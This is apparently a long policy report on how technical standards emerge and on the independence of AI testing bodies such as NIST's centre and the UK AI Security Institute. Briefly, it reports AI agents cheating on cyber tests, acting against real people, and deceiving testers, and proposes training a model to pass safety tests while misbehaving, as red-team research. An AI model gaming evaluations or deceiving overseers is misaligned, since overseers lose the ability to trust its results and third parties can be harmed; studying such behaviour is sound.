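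Bernstein's later count, in *Quantifying Risks in Cryptographic Selection Processes* (2023), is harder to dismiss. About half of the 69 accepted entries turned out to be weaker than NIST's minimum. Of the entries still unbroken after the first round, about a quarter were broken later. The share was more than a third among those that NIST selected for the second round. NIST's judges may have favoured fragile designs, or attackers may have concentrated on the selected entries because breaking a likely standard brings more fame than breaking a reject. Probably both played a part, but the figures don't show how much each contributed. Bernstein seems right that a contest is better at exposing broken designs than at choosing the safest of the survivors.

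### From publication to use

Engineers have dealt with some of this risk by combining ML-KEM with an older elliptic-curve method, as many browsers now do. Cloudflare explains that this secures the connection against both ordinary and quantum attacks. If someone breaks ML-KEM, the older method will still protect users as well as it did before.

Cloudflare carries a large share of the world's web traffic. It reports that support for post-quantum encryption among the browsers and other programs connecting to it rose from under 3 per cent at the start of 2024 to over 60 per cent in February 2026. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), most of its traffic from human users was using this encryption by October 2025, 14 months after NIST published the standards. Few safety standards spread that fast, but a handful of companies make nearly all browsers, and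 they could switch users over in an ordinary update.

Digital signatures have moved more slowly. The research organisation MITRE found that suppliers were already shipping the new key exchange while signatures lagged, according to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*. Replacing signatures is less urgent because a spy can't go back and forge a past one. It is also harder because the new signatures are large. A signature in the smallest version of NIST's main standard takes up 2,420 bytes, about 38 times as much as a common elliptic-curve signature. NIST is still looking for something better and is considering nine more candidates, according to Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it*.

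Legal pressure came after the standards. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for the switch, which supports an executive order and a White House memorandum directing federal agencies to move their most sensitive systems first. The order has a 2030 deadline, according to Cloudflare's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography at every approved key size after 2030, meaning organisations may keep using them only at their own risk. NIST can't fine a bank that ignores this, but suppliers who want to sell to the government have to comply, and they are unlikely to maintain a second, weaker product for everyone else.

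The standards have already proved useful against a threat that NIST did not have in mind in 2016. On 2 December 2026, US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptographic systems currently in use" but did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate switch and warned that adversaries were already collecting data to decrypt later (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies also urged faster adoption (Kovacs, 2026, *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). They could do so within days because a tested replacement existed.

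The replacement may need more testing too. *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic had announced possible limitations in the planned post-quantum defences days earlier. If AI systems can now find attacks that specialists missed for a decade, eight years of public scrutiny by people is weaker evidence of security than it was.

### Eight biomarkers

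The FDA has tried to turn research into shared standards by *qualifying* biomarkers. Once the FDA qualifies a biomarker, any drug company can rely on it for a stated purpose, called the context of use, without persuading the agency again. The programme grew out of the Critical Path Initiative's work on biomarkers, and Congress wrote it into law in 2016.

Applicants first send the FDA a letter of intent that describes the biomarker and the need for it. If the FDA accepts the letter, they submit a qualification plan, which sets out the evidence they have and how they will fill the gaps. They then collect the remaining evidence and submit a full package, and the FDA decides whether to qualify the biomarker. The FDA aims to review the letter in about three months, the plan in about six and the full package in about ten.

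By mid-2025 the FDA had accepted 61 projects into the programme and qualified eight biomarkers, the latest in 2018, according to an analysis by the US advocacy group Friends of Cancer Research. Reviews of the first two documents typically took about twice the target time, and applicants typically needed more than two and a half years to write the plan. None of the eight biomarkers was a surrogate endpoint, the type that would shorten trials most.

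One early case shows how narrow a qualification can be. Doctors usually detect kidney damage by measuring creatinine in the blood, which may not rise until the damage is extensive. A group of drug companies pooled their data on urinary proteins whose levels rise sooner, and in 2008 the FDA accepted seven of these proteins for use in rat studies. The agency took another ten years to qualify a panel of six for early trials in healthy people, and only alongside the usual tests.

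Part of the delay is scientific, because showing that a protein predicts injury in people requires data from many patients, including some who are injured. Companies also have little reason to pay for evidence that their rivals can use. A company can instead ask the FDA to accept a biomarker for its own drug as part of an ordinary application, which is quicker and keeps the data private. The FDA lists more than a hundred surrogate endpoints that it has accepted or would accept in this way, so its decisions on individual drugs have produced far more usable measures than its programme for standardising them.

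Cryptographers had a better reason to take part than kidney researchers did, because breaking a finalist algorithm can establish a young researcher's reputation. Confirming that a rival's kidney marker works does not bring that kind of recognition.

Still, the FDA has good reason to want strong evidence. Wrongly qualifying a measure misleads every trial that uses it, while wrongly accepting one in a single application misleads only that company's trial. The agency has also seen heart drugs suppress extra beats but increase deaths. But a programme that qualifies eight measures in 17 years is too slow for AI, where the models being measured may be obsolete before the first review ends.

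### Certifying a neural network for flight

Aviation has a longer tradition of certifying software, but its methods don't suit neural networks. Engineers normally have to trace each part of a flight program to a written requirement and test it against that requirement. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers set in training, and nobody can say which requirement any one of them serves.

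The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs, so it would eventually have to rule on neural networks in aircraft. In 2019 it started a joint study with Daedalean, a Swiss company developing cameras and neural networks for pilots. Their report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), worked through one example, a system that finds the runway in a camera image and guides the aircraft towards it.

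Engineers often draw the usual development process as a V, with design steps down one side and the matching tests up the other. EASA and Daedalean extended it into a W for neural networks. The developer first specifies the conditions the network has to handle, such as weather, light and types of runway, and collects data that cover them. The developer then trains the network and checks it on data not used in training. After converting the network to run on the aircraft's computer, the developer checks it again, because the conversion can change its behaviour. A second study, published in 2021, applied the method to a system that detects other aircraft, and added work on explainability and on how the network affects the safety of the whole system.

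EASA soon used the results in its first guidance on machine learning, published in December 2021. The guidance covered systems that assist a human and included the W-shaped process under the name "learning assurance". EASA extended it in 2024 to systems that share tasks with a human. The guidance set objectives that nobody knew exactly how to meet, so EASA commissioned another project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to look for methods. Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis studied how to show that training data are complete and representative, that a network will work on new data, and that small disturbances won't disrupt it. They reported in 2024. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, its first step towards formal rules on AI.

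This covers nearly every step from question to decision, and it took about six years. The US aviation regulator also studied landing guidance with Daedalean, which suggests the work was useful to an agency that had not commissioned the original report.

EASA could not have reached a usable standard through testing alone. Regulators want failures that would destroy a large airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this directly with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need about three billion flight hours (3 ÷ 10⁻⁹) without such a failure, which is over 340,000 years. Designers instead accept that a neural network will sometimes be wrong and surround it with other sensors and monitors that catch its mistakes, so the network itself only has to meet a reliability target modest enough to test.

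Daedalean had a commercial interest in the method, since it wanted to sell the kind of system it was helping EASA learn to approve. The later project partly offset this by bringing in other organisations, although Airbus isn't neutral either. A bigger obstacle to copying the approach is that a landing system has one job, so its designers can list the conditions it will meet and freeze the network before the flight. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot can't list what users will ask it, and so can't complete the first step of the W, on which all the others depend.

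### Guidance for frontier AI

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. It has three parts: helping industry develop standards and strengthening the US role in international standards bodies, supporting open protocols that let agents work together, and researching agents' security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency will produce voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards and build security evaluations that could help buyers compare products.

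NIST's agent initiative is meant to promote adoption as well as safety. NIST announced it as a way to get agents "widely adopted with confidence" and to cement American dominance, and planned listening sessions on what was holding back adoption. Secure agents would serve those aims, and companies may well follow standards that help them sell. But when a safety requirement would slow adoption, the writers of a standard with both purposes have no guidance on which should take priority.

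Much of the output so far is groundwork. In November 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems, including agents, and defences against them. NIST hopes the vocabulary will inform later standards, and comments close on 18 December. Shared definitions are necessary because two laboratories can't compare how often an attack succeeds until they agree on what counts as that attack. NIST's draft guides to automated benchmarks and to uplift studies set out procedures more directly.

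NIST wrote the benchmark guide mainly for technical staff at organisations that test or use AI systems, and asked readers which practices were already established and which were only emerging. It did not plan to publish the replies, although outsiders might be able to obtain them. A critic of the guide therefore can't easily see whether someone else has already found the same flaw, or whether NIST had a good answer. In the cryptography contest, critics posted their attacks in public and the designers answered them there.

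The guide influenced work abroad even before it was final. Ten members, including the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya, make up the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and reached a preliminary consensus that, according to NIST, reflected much of the American centre's own work. In July 2026 they completed their first best-practice document, which builds on NIST's draft.

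NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It tells them to decide why they are testing, define what they want to measure, and check that the test measures it before running anything. Much of the advice is precise. For example, evaluators who adjust prompts to get a model's best performance should divide the questions into separate sets: a few for exploring, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. Otherwise they would be tuning on the test, as the developers of the best speech system did on Switchboard.

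The suggested split is risky for small tests. With 100 questions, the final score would come from about 25 of them, and a score of 50 per cent would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Even with 600 questions, as in DualChem, the margin would be about eight points. NAAIMES acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more. It also tells evaluators to report uncertainty, so a careful reader of the results would at least see the problem.

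NAAIMES also warns of a risk in all of this work, that automating the grading creates pressure to study what a machine can score, "unintentionally privileging proxy measures over the construct of genuine interest". It recommends choosing deliberately whether to automate, and checking a sample of the automatic grades against human ones.

The same pressure shaped the scope, however. NAAIMES left out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave, and it gave no guidance on interpreting results. These omissions cover most of what a government would want to know about a dangerous model. Starting with the simplest tests is reasonable because new evaluators will probably run them first, and AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will turn to agents next. They have good reason to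 hurry, because in the same month AISI reported cheating in all of its tests of models' cyber abilities. It later disclosed that agents in one such test had acted against real people and organisations.

As a standard, the document has a clear purpose and most of a procedure, but it has no pass mark and nobody has to follow it. NAAIMES describes *preregistration* (fixing the experiments and drafting the report before seeing the model) as best practice in its glossary, but doesn't make it a step in the procedure. It is also unclear which steps an evaluator with little money can skip. According to AISI's account, France's evaluation institute has suggested that evaluators choose by first establishing what decision the work will inform and which results would change it.

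A reporting rule may be the easiest part to add, because it doesn't require anyone to know how safe an AI system needs to be. The Canadian AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to provide enough information for others to understand and trust their results, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation department (ISED). The institute would let evaluators withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or let a developer train on the test.

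### Inspect, a standard by use

AISI has had more success with software than any institute has had with guidance. In April 2024 it released Inspect, a program for running tests on language models. Each test has a set of questions, a method the model uses to try to answer them, and a scorer. Inspect sends the questions to whichever model the tester chooses, handles errors and logs everything. AISI later added a library of dozens of ready-made tests, tools for isolating agents from real computers, and a program for searching the logs.

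No law mentions Inspect, and competing frameworks are free. The best evidence that it has become a standard is that METR, a leading evaluator of AI agents, switched to it from software it had built itself. Apollo Research and the research group Epoch AI also adopted it. NAAIMES cites Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot as examples of good frameworks, but this is weaker evidence because AISI coordinated the network in 2026.

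Inspect spread because it saved people work. A laboratory that writes its test in Inspect can run it on dozens of models and share the code with others, who can then repeat the result. NIST's free scoring software appealed to speech researchers in the 1980s for similar reasons. Inspect also lets AISI influence researchers' habits without giving orders. UK Government BEIS's *Best Practices for Evaluations*, published from the government account that hosts AISI's code, includes a standard error in the minimum that contributors should report for each test, so a researcher who has never read a guide to statistics will report one by default.

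But Inspect standardises only how people run a test. A badly chosen test runs as smoothly as a good one and produces logs that look just as professional. Many evaluators also now rely on this software, which one government department pays for, and they would have to find a replacement at short notice if AISI stopped maintaining it.

### Europe's missing standards

The EU had the opposite problem because it created a legal duty before anyone knew how to meet it. Its AI Act became law in August 2024 and places requirements on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. For example, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The Act leaves the details to *harmonised standards*. Once the European Commission has listed a standard in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching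 part of the law.

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards on ten subjects by April 2025. They missed that deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, covered quality management, meaning how a company organises and documents its work. Standards writers had the most experience with that subject and needed the least new science for it. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for systems like those above, largely because the standards were not ready.

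Missing science is only part of the explanation. The Commission made its request more than a year before the Act was final, so the writers were working from a text that was still changing. They were also mostly volunteers who had to reach consensus across many countries. Existing international standards dealt mainly with risks to the company, whereas the Act is about risks to people's health, safety and rights. But even an efficient committee would have struggled to say what level of robustness is appropriate for a hiring system, because scientists' precise definition of robustness left out most real attacks, as the research on tiny changes to images showed.

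The deadline helped by bringing in companies that would have ignored a voluntary guide and by making the gaps in the science clear. The EU has been less ambitious with the most powerful general-purpose models. Its code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, requires their evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as NAAIMES notes. Developers have to show that their evidence is sound, but the EU doesn't first have to decide what score is safe. Because the EU belongs to NAAIMES, it could accept the network's procedures as one way to meet that requirement. That would give the network's guide users who have a requirement to meet, which it now lacks.

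### What the successful cases had

| Case | Procedure others can repeat | Pass mark or reporting rule | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum cryptography | Yes | Minimum security levels | Browser makers by choice, US agencies by order |
| Qualified biomarkers | Yes, for narrow purposes | Conditions set by the FDA | Drug companies that choose to |
| Neural networks in aircraft | Partly | Proposed by EASA | Companies seeking approval |
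| NAAIMES guidance | Mostly | Advice on reporting | Volunteers |
| Inspect | Yes | Default statistics only | Many evaluators, by choice |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | Mostly in draft | Mostly in draft | Companies selling in the EU, once the duties apply |

Whether results become a usable standard depends more on the order of events than on legal force. The EU achieved the least despite having the most legal force, while Inspect spread widely without any. NIST had finished standards before the government set its 2030 deadline, and EASA funded studies for several years before it proposed rules. A deadline set after this work speeds up adoption, but one set too early mostly produces standards on paperwork, because committees can agree on those in time.

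The people doing the work also need a reason to do it well. Cryptographers gained fame from breaking entries, and Inspect saved its users time. Biomarker qualification depends on companies paying for something their rivals will share, and it has progressed the slowest of the three. A safety institute could follow cryptography's example by paying for and publicising successful attacks on its own tests. A researcher who trained a model to pass a safety test while behaving badly elsewhere would reveal a flaw in the test, and anyone could check the result by running the model.

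The burden a standard places on its final users is easy to underestimate. People got post-quantum encryption in a browser update they didn't notice, but adoption of the new signatures lags because they are bulky, even though they come from the same contest and have the same official backing. An AI safety standard that adds three months to a release will also be adopted slowly, even if its science is good.

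EASA's case also suggests which AI systems might get a pass mark first. EASA could set objectives for a landing system because the system has one job, in conditions an engineer can list. A hospital's dictation software or a bank's fraud detector is closer to that than a general-purpose model is, and a buyer or regulator could set a tested minimum for it now. For the general-purpose models that worry safety institutes most, the science supports rules on how to test and what to disclose. It doesn't yet support a number below which a model is safe, so any number a regulator set now would be arbitrary.

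## Protecting the agenda from politics and from the companies it tests

NIST worked on the same question for the nearly eight years it took to produce its post-quantum cryptography standards. The US government's AI testing centre, by contrast, has had three names in under three years, and some of its research questions changed with the name.

### One centre, three names

The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. NIST said the institute's task was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. It drafted guidelines on misuse, and in late 2024 it and its British counterpart published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

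The institute's research changed before it was renamed. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future of AI. Axios (2025) reported that the administration was including the institute in its mass firings of probationary staff. Most of the institute's employees were on probation because it was so new.

A month later WIRED reported that NIST had issued new instructions to the outside scientists who worked with the institute. The skills it expected of them no longer included "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness", according to a reprint of the story, EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. NIST also cut references to labelling synthetic content and tracing its origin, which help people spot deepfakes, and asked the scientists to prioritise "reducing ideological bias".

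These instructions replaced fairness, a topic researchers had ways to measure, with ideological bias, which nobody had defined. To measure ideological bias, a team first has to decide what an unbiased answer to a political question would be. Fairness also has rival definitions, but researchers can at least compare error rates between groups, as NIST did for face recognition. Universities could still study fairness with their own money. NIST also kept publishing its comparisons after the instructions went out, so the change was narrower than the wording suggests.

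In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used "the guise of national security" to justify censorship and regulation (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The centre would now evaluate and enhance American innovation while keeping AI systems secure.

Under this name, the centre did get new questions to study. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. NIST described its international work as a way to reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. The National (2026) reported that in May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its partner consortium, which would focus on innovation and adoption. Yet one of the consortium's task groups covers bias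 effects, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026). NIST also restarted an earlier group on chemical and biological security.

The centre took its third name, CAISSI, after an executive order of 29 September 2026 replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day. Dinner (2026) reports in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* that NASA officials pushed staff to change communications and digital systems quickly.

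The third name has not obviously changed the research so far. It may cause confusion, though, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. A reader could easily think a guide to "SI-driven uplift" is about future machines, when it applies to chatbots that people already use.

The centre has worked on cyber attacks and on chemical and biological weapons under all three of its names. Official support shifted from work on fairness and deepfakes to work on Chinese models and commercial adoption. A researcher who wanted a long career on questions the US government cares about would have been safest studying weapons.

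### Reporting to the White House

The centre has had more trouble keeping its leaders. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the director's job after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. Khanna (2026), a letter from the senior Democrat on a House committee on China, identifies NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November.

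On 2 June President Trump signed an order on AI and security. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" for models' cyber abilities (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). It also let the NSA's director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

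In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited the news site The Information. By 8 November the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

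That last statement is too broad, because NIST released an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July, five weeks after the reported pause. It also published a joint assessment with the UK of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and later one of GLM-5.3. It then published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and on 24 November it released the draft guide to uplift studies.

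Government findings about American models are missing. Every assessment of a named model on NIST's list since June 2025 concerns a Chinese one. Even those reports now cover less than they did. Khanna complained that the latest ones left out results on propaganda and censorship, which the administration, in its own plan, had told the centre to study and, "as appropriate", publish.

The November guide fits this pattern. It may help a university run a better study of whether AI assists would-be weapon-makers, but the university won't learn what the government found when it tested the most capable American models. Without those results, outsiders can't check whether the guide's method works on the models that matter most.

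A White House official gave The Information a reason for some of this, saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier. Secrecy about cyber tests is easy to defend, since publishing the tests would help attackers and let developers train on them. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, pointing instead to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that he has commissioned from his science advisers.

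There is a decent case for the move, because an independent institute is not much use if nobody listens to it. Transformer, whose main funder also backs AI safety research, reports that the centre had only a peripheral role when the administration blocked two Anthropic models and delayed one of OpenAI's in 2026. The centre seems to have tested an Anthropic model days before the government acted, with little effect on the decision. Some people also told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring more money to the centre, which gets $10 million a year.

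But the change in reporting lines is much harder to defend when the centre isn't publishing its results. Publication would let outsiders look for signs of interference by the political officials who supervise the testers, and an independent supervisor could check the work even if the results stayed secret. Neither check currently exists for American models. No one has produced evidence that an official altered a finding, and it would be difficult for an outsider to get any.

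Members of both parties have objected. Budd, a Republican senator, supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the centre publish as much as possible, because open findings help other researchers.

### From "Safety" to "Security" in Britain

On 14 February 2025, days after the Paris summit, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the country's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team, run with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse.

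Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, defended the name by saying the institute had focused on security from the start. Kyle said its work would not change. This was true of most of the work, but bias was now excluded. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected that the government had made this exclusion explicit. Other British bodies, such as the data protection regulator, can still look into biased systems, but they do not have AISI's early access to models.

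The timing also made it look as if Britain wanted to please Washington. If so, the concession changed AISI's research less than safety researchers feared. Three months later AISI published an agenda that included emotional dependence on chatbots and overreliance on AI, neither of which is a security problem in the usual sense. That July it launched its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, which funds work central to the old meaning of "AI safety".

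Both governments therefore dropped much the same subject and kept working on the risk of weapons and cyber attacks. AISI fared better because it kept its money and its freedom to publish. In May 2026 it was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and it had released findings six days after the model's announcement, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Political interference is better judged by who can dismiss the director and whether awkward results still come out than by a change of name.

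### Company money

AISI's grant programme, the Alignment Project, has a different weakness in that some of its money comes from OpenAI, whose models AISI tests. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the total of just over £27 million, or about 21 per cent. At the average grant of £450,000, that pays for 12 of the 60 projects.

The industry's full share is larger than OpenAI's. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the other funders but doesn't give the amounts they contributed. The programme started with just over £15 million, so OpenAI supplied nearly half of the growth since then.

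OpenAI has said that its money does not influence selection and only lets AISI fund more of the projects that have already passed review. OpenAI also probably had little chance to influence the questions, because the government announced the contribution and the winners together in February 2026, five months after the first application deadline.

However, AISI had told applicants in its guidance that each funder in the coalition could score proposals by its own criteria. Both statements can be true if OpenAI joined after the scoring or chose not to score. Anthropic and Amazon joined the coalition before OpenAI and Microsoft, so it matters more which proposals, if any, they scored.

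AISI could test OpenAI's claim with records it presumably already has. If the money only extended the list of funded projects, removing it should leave the top 48 or so in the panel's ranking unchanged and cut the 12 below them. AISI could publish the ranking, with the names of rejected applicants removed, and state which funders had scored each proposal. It would need to explain any project that was funded ahead of higher-ranked ones.

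A second test would look for bias against awkward research. People who did not know which proposals won funding could sort the 101 shortlisted proposals by whether their results might embarrass a funder, for example by showing that a popular safety method fails. If the awkward proposals won as often as others with similar panel scores, that would be only mildly reassuring, because the numbers are small. If 20 of the 101 were awkward, the success rates of the two groups would have to differ by about 35 percentage points for the test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

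Neither test would detect influence that came earlier. A researcher who hopes to work at OpenAI may never submit a proposal the company would find awkward, and officials may avoid questions they expect funders to dislike. The only way to notice this is to look for obvious questions missing from the agenda.

The programme's advisory board includes a Google DeepMind researcher and Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and has chaired its safety committee. It also includes Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit, LawZero, won one of the grants. These ties do not mean that anyone behaved badly, and a board without them would leave out many of the people who know the subject best. But AISI should publish who recused themselves from which decisions.

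Personal conflicts are easier to remove. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026, so he gave up a great deal of money to avoid the conflict.

### Access to models

An institute that refused company money would still depend on the companies for access to their models. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre can force a company to hand over a model. In May 2026 the US centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the agreements without explanation, Transformer reports.

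A company that dislikes an institute's findings can delay giving it the next model, shorten the testing period or offer a more limited version. It may never need to do so if testers avoid anything they think would annoy it. There is little sign that this has made AISI timid. The New York Times reports that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities found by AISI in their own safety documents. They list none from the US centre. Companies benefit from these findings because they can fix weaknesses before criminals discover them. This may be why OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US centre more money and support.

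Everyone benefits when researchers find a way past a model's safeguards, but research on other questions may not suit everyone. AISI's researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, so they can show that a model deceives its testers but can't easily study whether a particular training method caused the deception. This lack of access limits the agenda even when no company interferes with a result. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so the public can't tell whether it is withholding the most damaging findings.

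Models with downloadable weights are an exception, because anyone can test them without permission. That may be one reason why the US centre's recent public reports are all about Chinese models, many of which have downloadable weights. NIST could publish detailed results on how well Kimi K3 exploits software flaws without risking its access to the next version. As a result, the public record is most detailed about the companies with the least influence in Washington.

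### The random number standard

NIST has already seen how a technical agency suffers when outsiders stop trusting it. In 2006 it published a standard with four methods for generating random numbers, which computers need to make secret keys. One of the methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step the generator has a secret number s. It adds Q to itself s times, by the curve's own rule of addition, to get the point sQ, and does the same with P. Writing x(·) for a point's first coordinate,

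output = x(sQ), without its first 16 bits

next secret number = x(sP)

Suppose somebody chose the points so that P = eQ and kept the number e. That person sees one output and tries each of the 65,536 possible values for the missing bits. The right guess reveals the point sQ. Multiplying it by e gives

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

and the first coordinate of sP is the next secret number. The person can now predict everything the generator produces, including other people's keys. Anyone who was given only P and Q would find it practically impossible to work out e.

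Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, then at Microsoft, pointed this out in 2007. They didn't accuse the NSA of keeping such a number, and nobody outside the agency could prove it, because the NSA had never explained how it chose the points. The method was also much slower than the alternatives, so there was little reason to use it, but NIST left it in the standard.

In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm the back door. Within days, NIST told people to stop using the method, and it later removed the method from the standard. That December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the method the default in a popular product. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product. In 2015, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruders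 had replaced Juniper's version of Q with their own, so someone else had used a feature that may have been meant for one spy agency.

People also came to distrust standards that had no known fault. Many engineers moved away from NIST's ordinary elliptic curves because the NSA had generated their constants from unexplained starting values. In 2018, experts at the International Organization for Standardization declined to add two NSA ciphers to one of its standards, partly because several countries' delegates no longer trusted the agency. In 2022, Daniel J. Bernstein, the critic of cryptographic contests, sued NIST for records of the NSA's part in the post-quantum competition, even though NIST had designed that competition to be open.

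In response, NIST asked a panel of outside experts, including the cryptographer Ron Rivest, to review what had happened. The panel reported in 2014 that NIST had relied too much on the NSA. It advised NIST to hire more cryptographers so that the agency could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. In 2016 NIST published rules for developing cryptographic standards, which emphasise public comment and openness about the NSA's role. NIST followed the same approach in its post-quantum competition, where the entries and the attacks on them were public.

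The June 2026 order moves somewhat in the other direction by giving the NSA a leading role in a secret test. The agency has excellent cyber experts and good reasons for secrecy, as it did in 2006. But the formula for Dual_EC_DRBG was public, so two outsiders could find the problem within about a year. Nobody outside government can inspect a classified benchmark that way. Foreign institutes have been willing to build on NIST's draft guides to AI testing, but they might stop if they suspected that political officials or spies had influenced the content.

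### Ways to protect an agenda

Reformers have proposed several safeguards, but each solves only part of the problem. The table is a rough judgement of what each would protect against.

| Safeguard | Sudden removal of a director | A block on publishing | Loss of access to models | Influence through money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for the director | Partly | No | No | No |
| Right to publish | No | Mostly | No | No |
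| Outside review | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Pooled funding | No | No | No | Mostly |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | No | Unclear | Only if companies have to join | Mostly |

A fixed term would have made it harder to remove Burns after four days, but that protection depends on limits to the president's power to fire officials. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including one on the dismissal of a trade commissioner, have made federal agencies less independent. Congress could still write the centre's duties into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June 2026, would do so and raise the centre's funding to $20 million. An administration that wanted to abandon a duty would then at least have to break the law or change it openly.

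A right to publish is probably the most worthwhile of these measures. The rule could give a company 60 days to fix a weakness, then require publication of everything except details that would help an attacker. Someone other than the company or the centre's political supervisors would have to approve what is left out. A company may refuse access on these terms, so governments would need to apply them to every developer, preferably by law. Joint testing with a partner abroad gives some of the same protection, since the partner may publish results that one government would rather withhold.

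Outside review worked fairly well for NIST in 2014, but it came only after the damage was done. A standing panel with security clearances could examine classified tests each year and report publicly on whether they were sound. The panel would still depend on officials to show it everything.

With pooled funding, companies pay into a common fund and have no say in how it is spent. AISI could come close to this by ending funders' right to score proposals. A compulsory fee on all developers would be stronger, because no single company could threaten to stop paying, but the industry as a whole could still bargain with the regulator. The FDA has collected such fees from drug companies since 1992, and they now cover about two-thirds of the cost of its drug reviews. It renegotiates its review targets with the industry every five years, and critics argue that this has made the agency care too much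 about speed.

The most ambitious proposal is the Federation of American Scientists' federal clearinghouse, which would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Companies now either test their own models or choose who does. Under the proposal, developers would pay fees into the system instead of paying an auditor directly. Caroline Siegel Singh, who co-wrote the proposal, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan experts would make policy in this area.

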